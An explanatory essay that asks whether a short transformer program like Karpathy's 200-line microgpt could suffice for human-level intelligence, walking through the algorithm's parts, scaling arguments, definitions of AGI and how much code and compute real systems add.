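# Is a short program enough for human-level intelligence? The simplicity of the transformer and the case for scaling it

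## What exactly is being claimed?

Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Nearly all of them share one design, the transformer, which a small group at Google published in 2017 as a method for machine translation. The design fits in a short program. In February 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published *microgpt*, a single file of about 200 lines of Python that uses no outside software libraries. It trains a small transformer on a list of names and then generates new ones. At the top of the file Karpathy wrote: "This file is the complete algorithm. Everything else is just efficiency." The model it trains belongs to the same family as the models behind the leading chatbots.

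Because of facts like this one, some researchers think general intelligence may need little more than a program this short, run on enough data with enough computing power. Others reply that the 200 lines are the least informative part of a chatbot, or that the right program is short but nobody has written it yet. Anyone can read the code, so the dispute is mainly over what it implies about intelligence.

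### How such a program learns

A neural network is a long calculation, mostly multiplications and additions, whose result depends on many adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Karpathy's network has 4,192 of them, and they start out random. A transformer is a neural network that alternates between attention, which moves information between positions in a text, and a small network that works on each position separately.

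Text enters the network as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. To keep things simple, Karpathy makes each letter a token and adds one more to mark where a name starts and ends, for 27 in all. The network's only task is next-token prediction, which means assigning a probability to every possible next token given the tokens so far. To write something, the program draws a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats.

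The loss is the average penalty for bad predictions. At each position it is

$$\text{loss} = -\ln p(\text{the token that actually came next})$$

so full confidence in the right token costs nothing, and a network that spreads its bets evenly over 27 tokens pays $-\ln(1/27) \approx 3.3$. In Karpathy's run the loss falls from there to about 2.37. That is the penalty for guessing evenly among roughly eleven tokens, which is some progress and still a long way from knowing the answer.

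During training, the program calculates how much a slight increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers it. Karpathy's file does this 1,000 times, using one name each time, in about a minute on a laptop. Afterwards it produces names such as "kamon", "jaire" and "vialan".

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations needed to train or run a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Commercial developers train models in two stages. In pre-training, which usually takes more compute, the network learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. The resulting network can continue a document but is not yet a chatbot. Post-training then trains it on chosen conversations, followed by reinforcement learning, in which the network generates answers, people or other programs score them, and training adjusts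 the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

### Four things called "the model"

When someone calls "the model" simple or gigantic, they may mean the training program, the data, the compute or the trained weights. The training program is the code that defines the network and adjusts its weights. The trained weights are the numbers that training produces, and a company runs them when a customer types a question.

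The code that runs a language model can be far smaller than the model's weights. In *A ChatGPT clone, in 3000 bytes of C, backed by GPT-2*, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini (2023) presents a program of about 3,000 bytes that holds a conversation using GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019. The program does no training and loads weights that OpenAI had already produced. Carlini remarks that it has essentially everything needed to run a state-of-the-art network "except for the actual model weights". The largest GPT-2 has about 1.6 billion weights at four bytes each, so its weights take up some two million times as much space as his program.

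The gap is wider in newer systems. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights and was pre-trained on 33 trillion tokens. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 400 billion weights, pre-trained on 17 trillion tokens. Each model activates only a fraction of its weights for each token, 49 billion in DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 13 billion in Trinity Large. The compute figures below are rough estimates, based on the common rule of thumb that pre-training takes six operations per active weight per token.

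| | microgpt | Arcee Trinity Large | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 1,000 names (of 32,033 in the file) | 17 trillion tokens | 33 trillion tokens |
| Pre-training compute | about 2 × 10⁸ FLOP | about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | about 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Trained weights | 4,192 | 400 billion | 1.6 trillion |

Karpathy's file is about ten kilobytes. Even at half a byte per weight, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's weights would take up about 800 gigabytes, eighty million times as much.

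The number of weights can grow like this because it barely depends on the length of the code. In a plain transformer of this type, the repeated layers hold about $12 L d^2$ weights, where $L$ is the number of layers and $d$ is the width, the number of values the network keeps for each token. Karpathy sets $L = 1$ and $d = 16$, which gives 3,072 of his 4,192 weights (the rest are in the lookup tables and the output step). GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, so the formula gives about 174 billion weights, close to the official total of 175 billion. Changing a few constants in Karpathy's file would specify a network of GPT-3's size without adding a line, although plain Python would be far too slow to train it.

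The 200 lines also don't show how the trained network does what it does, so a person can understand Karpathy's file completely and still have no idea how a chatbot translates a sentence. *Transformers for software engineers*, a post on the blog Made of Bugs by an engineer on Anthropic's interpretability team, compares the architecture to a strange machine's instructions and the weights to the operands, the values on which the instructions act. During training, the weights come to encode whatever procedure a large network uses to add two numbers or balance a parenthesis. The engineer's team tries to recover such procedures, and he likens the work to reverse-engineering a large program without its source code.

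### Four claims

Arguments about the short program tend to slide between the following claims, of which the first three rise in strength.

- Claim A: the program is short.
- Claim B: scaling that program produced the abilities that present systems have. Scaling means increasing the weights, data and compute while leaving the program essentially unchanged.
- Claim C: scaling it further, with minor changes, would reach human level.
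- Claim D: some short program would suffice for human-level intelligence, perhaps a different one.

Karpathy asserts A and much of B. He describes ChatGPT as the same core loop "scaled up enormously", with post-training to make it conversational. This is a claim about where existing abilities came from, not a prediction about future ones.

The best-known statement of claim C is the writer Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a response to GPT-3. GPT-3 had 117 times as many weights as GPT-2 and a design that Branwen considered obsolete, yet it could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its input. His "strong scaling hypothesis" is that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can train ever larger networks and more sophisticated behaviour will follow, because such behaviour is the easiest way to do well on large amounts of varied data. Sam Altman, the head of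 OpenAI, expressed a similar idea when he wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it" (quoted in Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*).

If intelligence grows with the logarithm of resources, each tenfold increase in resources adds one equal step of intelligence. Three more steps would then require a thousand times today's resources, and ten more would require ten billion times. Even if the formula always holds, claim C could fail in practice, because the formula doesn't show how many steps away human-level intelligence is. The Notes from the Circus essay also raises a more basic objection, that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in equal steps along one line.

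Claim D has a more mixed group of sympathizers, including people who reject C. In *What Good Does Knowledge of LLMs Do?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares stress that the transformer is simple and that a handful of people devised it. They write that the next breakthrough of that kind "might or might not" carry AI past a critical threshold. They are open to D more than they endorse it, and their position does not depend on the transformer being the right program. It is also possible to believe that compute matters and doubt D. In 2020, Branwen attributed such a view to the laboratory DeepMind, in which intelligence would need many large modules, each invented and tuned separately, roughly like the parts of a mammal's brain.

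If A and C are both true, and the minor changes in C stay minor, then D is also true, because the transformer would be the short program. The reverse does not hold, because the right program might be short but unlike anything now in use.

### Why shortness settles so little

Karpathy's own file shows why A does not imply B. It contains the complete algorithm, but its output is "vialan". ChatGPT differs from it by having more weights, more and better text, post-training, and refinements to the design, all of which are either outside those 200 lines or changes to them. Measuring how much of the improvement comes from scale requires comparing training runs, because the number of lines doesn't show it.

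The step from A to C fails for a different reason, which is that a short program can be excellent in theory and useless in practice. The standard example is AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical scheme for an ideal agent. AIXI considers every program that could have generated its observations so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward under that weighting. Its definition fits on a line or two, but no computer can carry it out exactly, and close approximations need far too much computation to be practical.

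Branwen, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, raised the worry that predicting text might be one more algorithm of this sort. Skills like logical reasoning might leave such faint traces in writing that learning them would take more text than exists. The networks might have to be larger by a hundred orders of magnitude. Abstraction might require another architecture, or models might keep learning surface facts without ever learning anything deeper. He concluded that the approach works after all, but he based this on GPT-3's results and could not have inferred it from the code alone. Those results were evidence only about the scale GPT-3 had reached, so B does not imply C either.

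To justify D, someone would have to produce a short program that reaches human level, or find an independent reason, perhaps from theory or biology, to think that one exists. A short program that does something impressive is not enough. D also needs more careful wording, because schemes like AIXI make it nearly trivial if compute is unlimited. The interesting version of D is that a short program can reach human level with resources people could actually assemble.

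The claim needs a similar caveat about data. Branwen points out that logic, causality and history are implicit in human writing, and a program trained on trillions of tokens of it gets them from the text rather than from its own code. Whether the short program is "enough" depends on whether one counts that text as part of the recipe or part of the environment, and people who agree on every technical fact could still disagree about that.

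### What counts as human level

Claims C and D both use the term "human level", which is the least precise term in the debate. Human-level intelligence is roughly the ability to match people across most cognitive tasks, including learning new ones. The more common term is artificial general intelligence, or AGI. It began in technical papers, and its meaning "has slipped" since then, according to the subtitle of *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (Musser, 2026). There was little agreement on what intelligence meant to begin with. The researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected some seventy definitions of it.

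One family of definitions goes by breadth of professional work. The most exact recent version comes from a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies prediction, ran in April and May 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), an AGI is a commercially available system that meets two conditions. It can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. And running it costs no more than five times the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% probability that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and a median date of 2050 if so. (Those are forecasts about AI of any design. An expert who expects the transformer to give way to something else can share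 them.)

OpenAI's charter has a similar but looser test, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Most" is much weaker than "every", and the test sets no limit on cost.

The computer scientist François Chollet, by contrast, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it starts with and how much experience it gets. On this view, skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because enough practice or built-in knowledge can produce it.

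Claim C can be true under one of these definitions and false under another. If further scaling yielded a system that beat strong professionals in every office occupation, at twice their wages, because its training covered all those occupations in depth, it would pass the Forecasting Research Institute's test. But if that system needed ten thousand worked examples to learn a new kind of job that a new employee learns in a week, it would fall well short of people by Chollet's standard, and C would be false. Another system might master unfamiliar tasks as quickly as a person does but cost fifty times as much per hour. It would meet Chollet's standard and fail the survey's cost limit. That limit matters for scaling because bigger networks generally cost more to run.

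Chollet's definition is also ambiguous about when to start counting experience. A person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about 190,000 years to get through DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training text. If all of that text counts as experience, a transformer is an extremely inefficient learner. If it counts as part of what the system starts with, somewhat like what evolution gives a newborn, then only performance on the new task matters, and the transformer comes much closer to a person.

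These differences already have practical consequences. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that for him personally "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares Astra's results against several proposed tests. One is ARC-AGI-3, which descends from a benchmark Chollet devised and requires a system to explore unfamiliar environments and work out their rules and goals without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the testers' standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning state between requests. Neither Huang nor Brockman had specified a definition of AGI or a score that would qualify as AGI.

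## What does the whole program do, step by step?

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the design in Karpathy's file, as a translation system. At the time, the best translation systems were recurrent or convolutional networks. A recurrent network reads a sentence one token at a time and keeps a running summary, while a convolutional network combines each token with its neighbours. The strongest of these systems also used attention to link the part that read the source sentence to the part that wrote the translation. The survey *Attention Mechanism in Neural Networks* (2022) reports that researchers had proposed such mechanisms by 2015 and then mostly modified them or tried them on other tasks. The transformer dropped recurrence and convolution and kept attention. On an English-to-German test, it scored 28.4 in BLEU, a measure of overlap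 with human translations, which was more than two points above the best earlier result. It also took significantly less time to train.

A transformer trains faster than a recurrent network because attention can process all the tokens of a training text at once, which suits chips that do many multiplications in parallel. A recurrent network has to finish the ninth token before it can start on the tenth.

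The original 2017 transformer had two halves, an encoder that read the source sentence in both directions and a decoder that wrote the translation. A GPT (generative pre-trained transformer) is the decoder on its own. It has no source sentence, so it continues a text, and each position can draw only on itself and on earlier positions. Phuong and Hutter (2022), in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, point out that the original is more complicated than its successors because it was built for translation. Karpathy's file follows GPT-2, with a few simplifications.

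### From names to numbers

The program downloads a list of 32,033 names, shuffles it, and collects every distinct character. It numbers the letters alphabetically from 0 to 25 and gives the number 26 to a boundary token, which marks the start and end of each name. The name "emma" becomes 26, 4, 12, 12, 0, 26. These numbers are only labels, and the network never does arithmetic with them.

A sequence of six tokens gives five prediction problems. The network should predict "e" from the boundary token alone, "m" from the boundary token and "e", and so on, until it should predict another boundary token from the whole name. It learns when to stop from the last problem. The file allows sixteen positions, exactly enough for a boundary token and the longest name in the list, which has fifteen letters.

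### Automatic differentiation

Before it defines the network, the file defines a way to automatically calculate each weight's gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. The program records its arithmetic as it calculates the loss, then works backward through the record to calculate the gradients.

Each number in the calculation is an object that stores its value, the numbers it was calculated from, and its rate of change with respect to each of them. For example, if $v = a \times b$, then $v$ changes $b$ times as fast as $a$ does, and $a$ times as fast as $b$ does. The file defines a rule like this for addition, multiplication, powers, logarithms, exponentials and a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. It builds subtraction and division from these.

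The chain rule from calculus then links the small steps together. If $L$ is the loss and $c$ is any number in the calculation,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial c} = \sum_{v} \frac{\partial L}{\partial v} \cdot \frac{\partial v}{\partial c}$$

where the sum runs over every $v$ that the program computed directly from $c$. The program starts at the loss, whose rate of change with respect to itself is 1, and works backwards until it reaches the weights.

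Karpathy gives a small example. Let $a = 2$, $b = 3$ and $L = ab + a$, so $L = 8$. The gradient of $b$ is $a$, which is 2. The number $a$ affects $L$ both through the product (contributing 3) and directly (contributing 1), so its gradient is 4. Raising $a$ by 0.001 therefore raises $L$ by 0.004.

The machinery takes up about forty of the file's lines, and *The Illustrated MicroGPT* quotes Karpathy on getting the file from 243 lines to 200 by simplifying this part. The machinery is also very slow, because every multiplication creates a new object, roughly seven thousand objects per letter. One reader who posted benchmarks under Karpathy's file rewrote the program with whole-matrix operations and gradients derived by hand, and the new version ran about 250 times faster. The reader also checked those gradients by nudging the numbers and measuring the effect, and the largest error was around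 a billionth. The fast version does the same mathematics, which is decent support for Karpathy's line about efficiency, at least at this scale.

### Sixteen numbers per position

The network represents each token as a list of sixteen numbers, called an embedding, which it looks up in a table with one row per token. A second table has one row per position. The program adds the two rows, so the result depends on both the token and its position in the name.

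Dropping the position table would hurt the predictions, because a one-layer network could no longer use the order of the earlier letters. It would make identical predictions after "emm" and "mem", since both end in "m" and contain one "e" and two "m"s.

At several points the program also rescales the sixteen numbers so that their typical size is 1:

$$\text{norm}(x)_i = \frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{16}\sum_j x_j^2 + 0.00001}}$$

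This keeps the numbers from growing or shrinking as they pass through the network, which would make training unstable. The tiny constant prevents division by zero.

### Attention

Attention is the only part of the network where information passes from one position to another. At each position the program multiplies the sixteen numbers by three different matrices of weights to produce three new lists, called the query, the key and the value. Roughly, the query describes what information would be useful at the current position, the key describes what a position contains, and the value is what that position passes on if its key matches the query. These descriptions are an interpretation to help people understand the code, which specifies only three matrix multiplications and leaves training to determine what role each one plays.

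To compare a query $q$ with a key $k$, the program multiplies matching entries and adds up the results (the dot product, $q \cdot k$). A large result means a good match. It then turns these scores into shares that add up to 1, using a function known as softmax:

$$\text{softmax}(s)_t = \frac{e^{s_t}}{\sum_u e^{s_u}}$$

The output is the average of the values, weighted by those shares. If we stack the queries, keys and values for all positions as the rows of matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the whole operation is

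$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in each query and key. In Karpathy's file $d = 4$.

Here is one step by hand. Suppose the program is partway through "emma" and has just read the first "m". Three positions are available: the boundary token, the "e" and the "m" itself. Karpathy suggests that a network predicting the next letter of this name might learn a query for recent vowels, so let the query be $(2, 0, 1, 0)$ and let the "e" have a key that matches it well. (The numbers are invented, and real ones are rarely this tidy.)

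| Position | Key | Dot product with the query | Divided by √4 | Exponential | Share | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| boundary | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 9% | (0, 0, 2, 0) |
| e | (2, 0, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 67% | (3, 1, 0, 0) |
| m | (0, 1, 2, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 24% | (0, 2, 0, 1) |

The exponentials add up to 11.11, and dividing each by that total gives the shares. The first entry of the output is $0.67 \times 3 \approx 2.00$, because only the "e" has a nonzero number in that slot. Doing the same for the other entries gives $(2.00, 1.15, 0.18, 0.24)$. The position of the "m" now holds a list of numbers that comes mostly from the "e".

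Without the division by $\sqrt{d}$, the "e" would have a share of 87%. Dot products tend to grow as the lists get longer, and an annotated version of the file, *microgpt.py*, explains that the division keeps them from saturating softmax. When softmax is saturated, one position takes nearly the whole share and small changes in the weights hardly alter the result, so training gets little information about how to adjust the weights.

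Training fixes the matrices that produce queries and keys, but the program computes the shares, such as the 67% in this example, afresh for every text. In an ordinary layer of a neural network, the proportions in which inputs get mixed are the weights themselves, so they stay the same for every input. Attention can mix the same positions in very different proportions depending on what they contain, and the same code works for three tokens or three thousand.

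Karpathy's network runs four of these calculations, called heads, side by side. Each head uses a different four of the sixteen numbers in the query, key and value, so the heads can pick out different things. The program joins the four outputs into a list of sixteen numbers and multiplies it by one more matrix.

The program reads from left to right and adds each key and value to a list as it goes. Later letters aren't in the list yet, so the file needs no explicit step to stop the network from using them. Larger systems process all positions of a training text at once, so they have to block later positions explicitly. In Phuong and Hutter's version, the program sets the score of every later position to minus infinity. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so those positions get no share, just as if they weren't in the list.

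### The per-position network and the additions

The per-position network, which comes after attention, has two steps:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_2 \max(0,\, W_1 x)$$

$W_1$ turns the sixteen numbers into 64, the maximum replaces the negative ones with zero, and $W_2$ turns the 64 back into sixteen. (MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, an old name for this kind of network.) Without the maximum, the wide middle stage would add nothing, because multiplying by two matrices in a row is equivalent to multiplying by a single one.

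The program never replaces the sixteen numbers with the output of attention or of the per-position network. It adds the output to what was already there. A full layer is therefore

$$x \leftarrow x + W_o\,\text{heads}(\text{norm}(x))$$

$$x \leftarrow x + \text{MLP}(\text{norm}(x))$$

These additions are called residual connections, and they matter most in deep networks. If a layer computes $x + f(x)$, the rate of change of its output with respect to its input is $1 + f'(x)$. Because of the 1, the gradient can pass back to earlier layers even where $f'(x)$ is close to zero.

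Karpathy's network has one layer. A deeper network repeats the same two lines with different weights in each layer. At the end, the program multiplies the sixteen numbers by a final matrix to get 27 scores, one for each possible next token, and softmax turns them into probabilities.

The function that does all of this, from the lookup tables to the 27 scores, is 35 lines long.

### Where the 4,192 weights are

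Every weight in the network belongs to one of the matrices above, so the total is easy to check.

| Matrix | Size | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Token table | 27 × 16 | 432 |
| Position table | 16 × 16 | 256 |
| Output scores | 27 × 16 | 432 |
| Attention (query, key, value, output) | four of 16 × 16 | 1,024 |
| Per-position network | 64 × 16 and 16 × 64 | 2,048 |
| Total | | 4,192 |

The repeated layers have $12Ld^2$ weights in total, where $d$ is the width and $L$ is the number of layers. Each layer is made up of the attention and per-position matrices. Attention has four $d \times d$ matrices, or $4d^2$ weights, and the per-position network has two $4d \times d$ matrices, or $8d^2$ weights. So each layer has $12d^2$ weights, and two thirds of them are in the per-position network, which doesn't move information between positions. The number of heads doesn't affect the total, because heads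 only divide up the same matrices.

Doubling the number of layers doubles the number of weights in them, and doubling the width quadruples it. The layers also hold a larger share of all the weights as networks grow. The lookup tables and output scores hold more than a quarter of the weights in Karpathy's network but almost none in GPT-3.

### Learning from one name

The loss for a name is the average penalty over its predictions. For a name with $n$ of them,

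$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t)$$

where $x_1$ is the boundary token at the start. The chain rule gives a neat result for the 27 scores that feed into each prediction. The gradient of a score is the probability that the network gave to that token, minus 1 if the token is the one that actually came next. (Each then gets divided by $n$, because of the averaging.) An untrained network gives every token a probability of about 0.04, so the right token's score has a gradient of about −0.96 and each of the other 26 scores has one of about 0.04. Training therefore raises the right score a lot and lowers each of the others slightly. As the network's probability for the right token approaches 1, all these gradients shrink towards zero.

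From the scores, the backward pass carries the gradients through the layer to all the weights. The simplest way to use them would be gradient descent, which subtracts from each weight a fixed fraction of its gradient. Phuong and Hutter write their training procedure that way, and add that in practice people mostly use a refinement, Adam. Karpathy's file uses Adam too. For each weight $\theta$ with gradient $g$ it keeps two running averages, one of recent gradients and one of recent squared gradients:

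$$m \leftarrow 0.85\,m + 0.15\,g \qquad v \leftarrow 0.99\,v + 0.01\,g^2$$

Both start at zero, so early on they are too small. At step $s$ the program corrects for this and then moves the weight:

$$\hat m = \frac{m}{1-0.85^{s}} \qquad \hat v = \frac{v}{1-0.99^{s}} \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+10^{-8}}$$

The learning rate $\eta$ begins at 0.01 and falls in a straight line towards zero over the 1,000 steps.

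On the first step, $\hat m = g$ and $\hat v = g^2$, so the fraction is almost exactly 1 or −1, and a weight with any appreciable gradient moves by about 0.01, however large the gradient is. The random initial weights have a typical size of 0.08, so a single early step can change a weight noticeably. Later, a weight still moves by about the full learning rate if its gradients keep the same sign, but it barely moves if they keep changing sign, because they then cancel out in $m$ but not in $v$.

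*Training and Results*, a page from an online guide that rebuilds the program piece by piece, compares Adam with plain gradient descent on the names. Adam's loss drops faster and ends lower. Adam needs two extra numbers per weight, but only during training.

### Generating names

To invent a name, the program starts from a boundary token and draws letters until it draws another boundary token or runs out of positions. Before each draw, it divides the network's scores by a setting called the temperature, here 0.5. This squares each letter's probability and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If three letters had probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, these would become about 78%, 20% and 2%.

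So the published names look somewhat more plausible than they would at a temperature of 1. That setting would leave the network's probabilities unchanged, and unlikely letters would appear more often.

### What the run is evidence of

The file fixes its random numbers in advance, so anyone can repeat Karpathy's run. *Micro-GPT art project by Andrej Karpathy*, a teaching notebook, repeats it and gets the same twenty names in the same order, from "kamon" to "anton". The last loss printed in the notebook is 2.6497, so Karpathy's figure of 2.37 for the loss after training can't be the last line the program prints. Each printed loss is for a single name, and some names are much harder to predict than others. In the first ten steps of Karpathy's published log, the loss jumps around between 2.90 and 3.42. It is safer to read 2.37 as a rough level than as an exact final result.

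The improvement is real learning, not memorization. The program computes the loss on each name before it adjusts any weights for that name, and it stops long before it has gone through the list once. So unless the list contains duplicates, every printed loss is for a name the network has not trained on yet, and these losses fall.

The twenty invented names are less informative. They include "ann", "anna" and "lara", and the program doesn't check whether the names it produces are already in the list, so they may not all be new. They are also weak evidence that attention contributes anything. *Training*, another page of the MicroGPT Visualized guide, starts with a much simpler model, a 27 × 27 table of how often each token follows each other token. This model has no neural network or gradients and is trained by counting.

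Karpathy lists three regularities that a network can learn from names: names often begin with a consonant, "q" and "u" tend to go together, and three consonants in a row are rare. The counting table can capture the first two, since each concerns only a pair of neighbouring tokens, but the third requires looking further back than the current letter. So most of what makes "kamon" look like a name might come from letter pairs. Finding out how much the rest of the model adds would require comparing losses with and without attention.

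The run shows that the file is complete. A reader can trace any of the resulting numbers back through operations as simple as multiplication. The program can also train on other kinds of short text. Karpathy says you can replace the names with city names, English words or short poems without changing the rest of the code, though for poems you would also have to raise the limit of sixteen positions. Otherwise the program would train only on the first sixteen characters of each line.

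### The same algorithm in fifty lines

Phuong and Hutter (who devised AIXI), both at DeepMind, tried to fit the whole program on a page before Karpathy did. They did it out of annoyance. Five years after the transformer appeared, they wrote, nobody had published pseudocode for it as far as they knew. Pseudocode is a precise description of an algorithm for human readers, which a computer can't run directly. Papers described the design in diagrams and prose, or as a list of changes to an earlier model that nobody had described exactly either. Theorists who wanted to prove something about transformers had to guess the details or read through the source code.

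Their essentially complete pseudocode for a GPT is about 50 lines long and covers attention, normalization, the forward pass, training and text generation. They contrast this with the thousands of lines in typical real implementations and the 2,000 lines in one self-contained C program.

The factor of four between their count and Karpathy's is mostly due to notation. Phuong and Hutter write an operation on a whole matrix as one symbol, where Karpathy needs a loop. They write the gradient as $\nabla \text{loss}$ and leave its calculation to existing tools, so they don't need Karpathy's forty lines of automatic differentiation. Otherwise, their version follows GPT-2 more closely and includes details that Karpathy dropped, such as constants added after each matrix multiplication, learned scaling factors in the normalization, and a smoother function in place of the maximum. Both versions perform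 the operations within a layer in the same order.

The pseudocode also makes it possible to say exactly how models differ. By this account, GPT-3 is identical to GPT-2 except that it is larger and each token's attention uses only a subset of the earlier text. Gopher, a DeepMind language model, switches to the simpler normalization that Karpathy also uses and handles positions differently.

Gato is a DeepMind network that plays Atari games, captions images, holds conversations and controls a robotic arm. In Phuong and Hutter's pseudocode, it differs from GPT-2 only in the line that turns tokens into lists of numbers. But that line stands for separate code for each type of data. For images, the code cuts the picture into squares of 16 × 16 pixels and passes them through part of another neural network, whose output goes to the transformer.

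## How much does the line count leave out?

Anyone can shorten a program by keeping some of its code elsewhere, as Phuong and Hutter did with the single line for images in Gato. Karpathy's 200 lines use no outside libraries, so very little of their code is kept elsewhere, but they run slowly. Karpathy thinks everything beyond them "is just efficiency", a claim that can be checked against larger programs for the same job.

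### Larger programs for the same job

OpenAI's published model file for GPT-2 has 174 lines, fewer than Karpathy's, but it only defines the network. It has no code for training the network or turning text into tokens, and it relies on TensorFlow, Google's neural-network library, for every matrix multiplication.

Karpathy's earlier project *nanoGPT* has about 300 lines each for the network and the training loop. It relies on PyTorch, a library that provides automatic differentiation, optimizers such as Adam, and fast code for GPUs (graphics processing units, chips that do many multiplications at once). It reproduces the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, in about four days on eight GPUs.

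Another of Karpathy's projects, *llm.c*, trains GPT-2 without PyTorch, using about 1,000 lines of C on an ordinary processor. He at first put the GPU version at about 2,000 lines, and it later grew to about 3,000. That count leaves out NVIDIA's libraries for matrix multiplication and attention, and the libraries that pass data between chips.

Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025) covers the whole path to a small chatbot: tokenization, pre-training, post-training, testing, and a web page to chat on. It has 8,304 lines in 44 files by its own count, plus a 2,004-line list of the outside packages it needs. Willison's *13th October 2025* (2025) describes it as mostly Python using PyTorch, with a little Rust for tokenization.

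Counts of PyTorch's code vary widely. *Source lines of code*, published by the makers of OpenNN, a competing library, gives 834,319 lines of C and C++, or 920,576 with GPU code. Both figures exclude blank lines, comments and all of PyTorch's Python. An answer on PyTorch's forum, in *How many lines of code does PyTorch consist of?*, gives 220,718. That figure may be only a partial total, because the command in the answer can print several of them when there are many files, or it may date from when PyTorch was smaller.

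| Program | Lines | What the count covers | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| microgpt | 200 | network, gradients, training, generation | Python |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 file | 174 | network only | TensorFlow, NumPy |
| nanoGPT | about 600 | network and training loop | PyTorch |
| llm.c, ordinary processor | about 1,000 | network, gradients, training | a C compiler, and Python scripts to prepare data and starting weights |
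| llm.c, GPU | about 2,000, later 3,000 | the same, with GPU code | NVIDIA's compiler and libraries |
| nanochat | 8,304 | everything from tokens to chat page | PyTorch and other packages |
| PyTorch | 834,319 to 920,576 | compiled code only | compilers, chip makers' libraries |

Commercial-scale training also needs software that divides one model among many chips. NVIDIA's Megatron-LM library, which works with PyTorch, provides several ways to do this.

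Adding PyTorch to nanoGPT's 600 lines would overstate the code needed, because the total would be nearly a million lines and most of PyTorch exists for other kinds of network and other hardware. llm.c trains the same model without PyTorch, and Karpathy measured it as about 7% faster than a current version of PyTorch. But llm.c's line count is too low, because it relies on NVIDIA's libraries for much of the computation. Karpathy remarks that handing matrix multiplication to NVIDIA's library takes one readable line. Even microgpt needs Python, which takes up 107 megabytes by his figure.

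### Four billion years

We can calculate how much efficiency the short file gives up. Of Karpathy's 4,192 weights, 3,504 take part in multiplications (the rest are in the two lookup tables). At six operations per weight per token and about seven predictions per name, 1,000 names require roughly 150 million operations. The run takes about a minute, so the program does about 2.5 million useful operations a second.

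OpenAI trained GPT-3's 175 billion weights on about 300 billion tokens, which makes roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. At microgpt's speed,

$$\frac{3 \times 10^{23}}{2.5 \times 10^{6}} = 1.2 \times 10^{17}\ \text{seconds} \approx 3.8\ \text{billion years}$$

That is a little less than the age of the Earth. The estimate may be too low, since Karpathy also writes that one training step "takes seconds", which doesn't fit with 1,000 steps in a minute. If each step took one second, it would be over 60 billion years.

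The program would run out of memory long before that. Karpathy's program creates about two objects per weight for each token, and keeps them all until it has calculated the gradients. A single text of 2,048 tokens, the longest GPT-3 could handle, would require about 700 trillion objects. Even at 100 bytes each, they would fill 70 million gigabytes. With enough memory, the program would still stop with an error, because the function that works backwards through the calculation calls itself once for every link in a chain of additions. GPT-3's width makes chains of more than 12,000 links, and Python allows only about 1,000 nested calls by default.

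Better code closes much of the gap without special hardware. In a test on Karpathy's laptop, llm.c took about 1.3 seconds per training step on 256 tokens with the 124-million-weight GPT-2. That is about 150 billion operations a second, some 60,000 times microgpt's rate, though Karpathy may have used different laptops for the two. Training GPT-3 at that rate would still take more than 60,000 years. nanochat does about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations in three hours on eight of NVIDIA's H100 chips, or over 4 × 10¹⁴ per chip per second. At that rate, one H100 would take about twenty years to train GPT-3, and a thousand would take about a week if they lost no time to communication.

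Without the omitted code, no one could carry out the computation. Some of that code also changes the result, although the word "efficiency" suggests that it doesn't.

### Attention without the table of scores

A kernel is a small program that runs on a GPU. A fused kernel does several operations in a row without sending the intermediate results to the GPU's main memory and back. FlashAttention is the best-known fused kernel for attention.

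The obvious way to compute attention is to write out a table with a score for every pair of positions. A network of GPT-3's shape, with 96 heads in each of 96 layers, would produce about 39 billion scores for one text of 2,048 tokens. A GPU can multiply much faster than it can move numbers to and from its main memory, so it would spend much of its time waiting for data.

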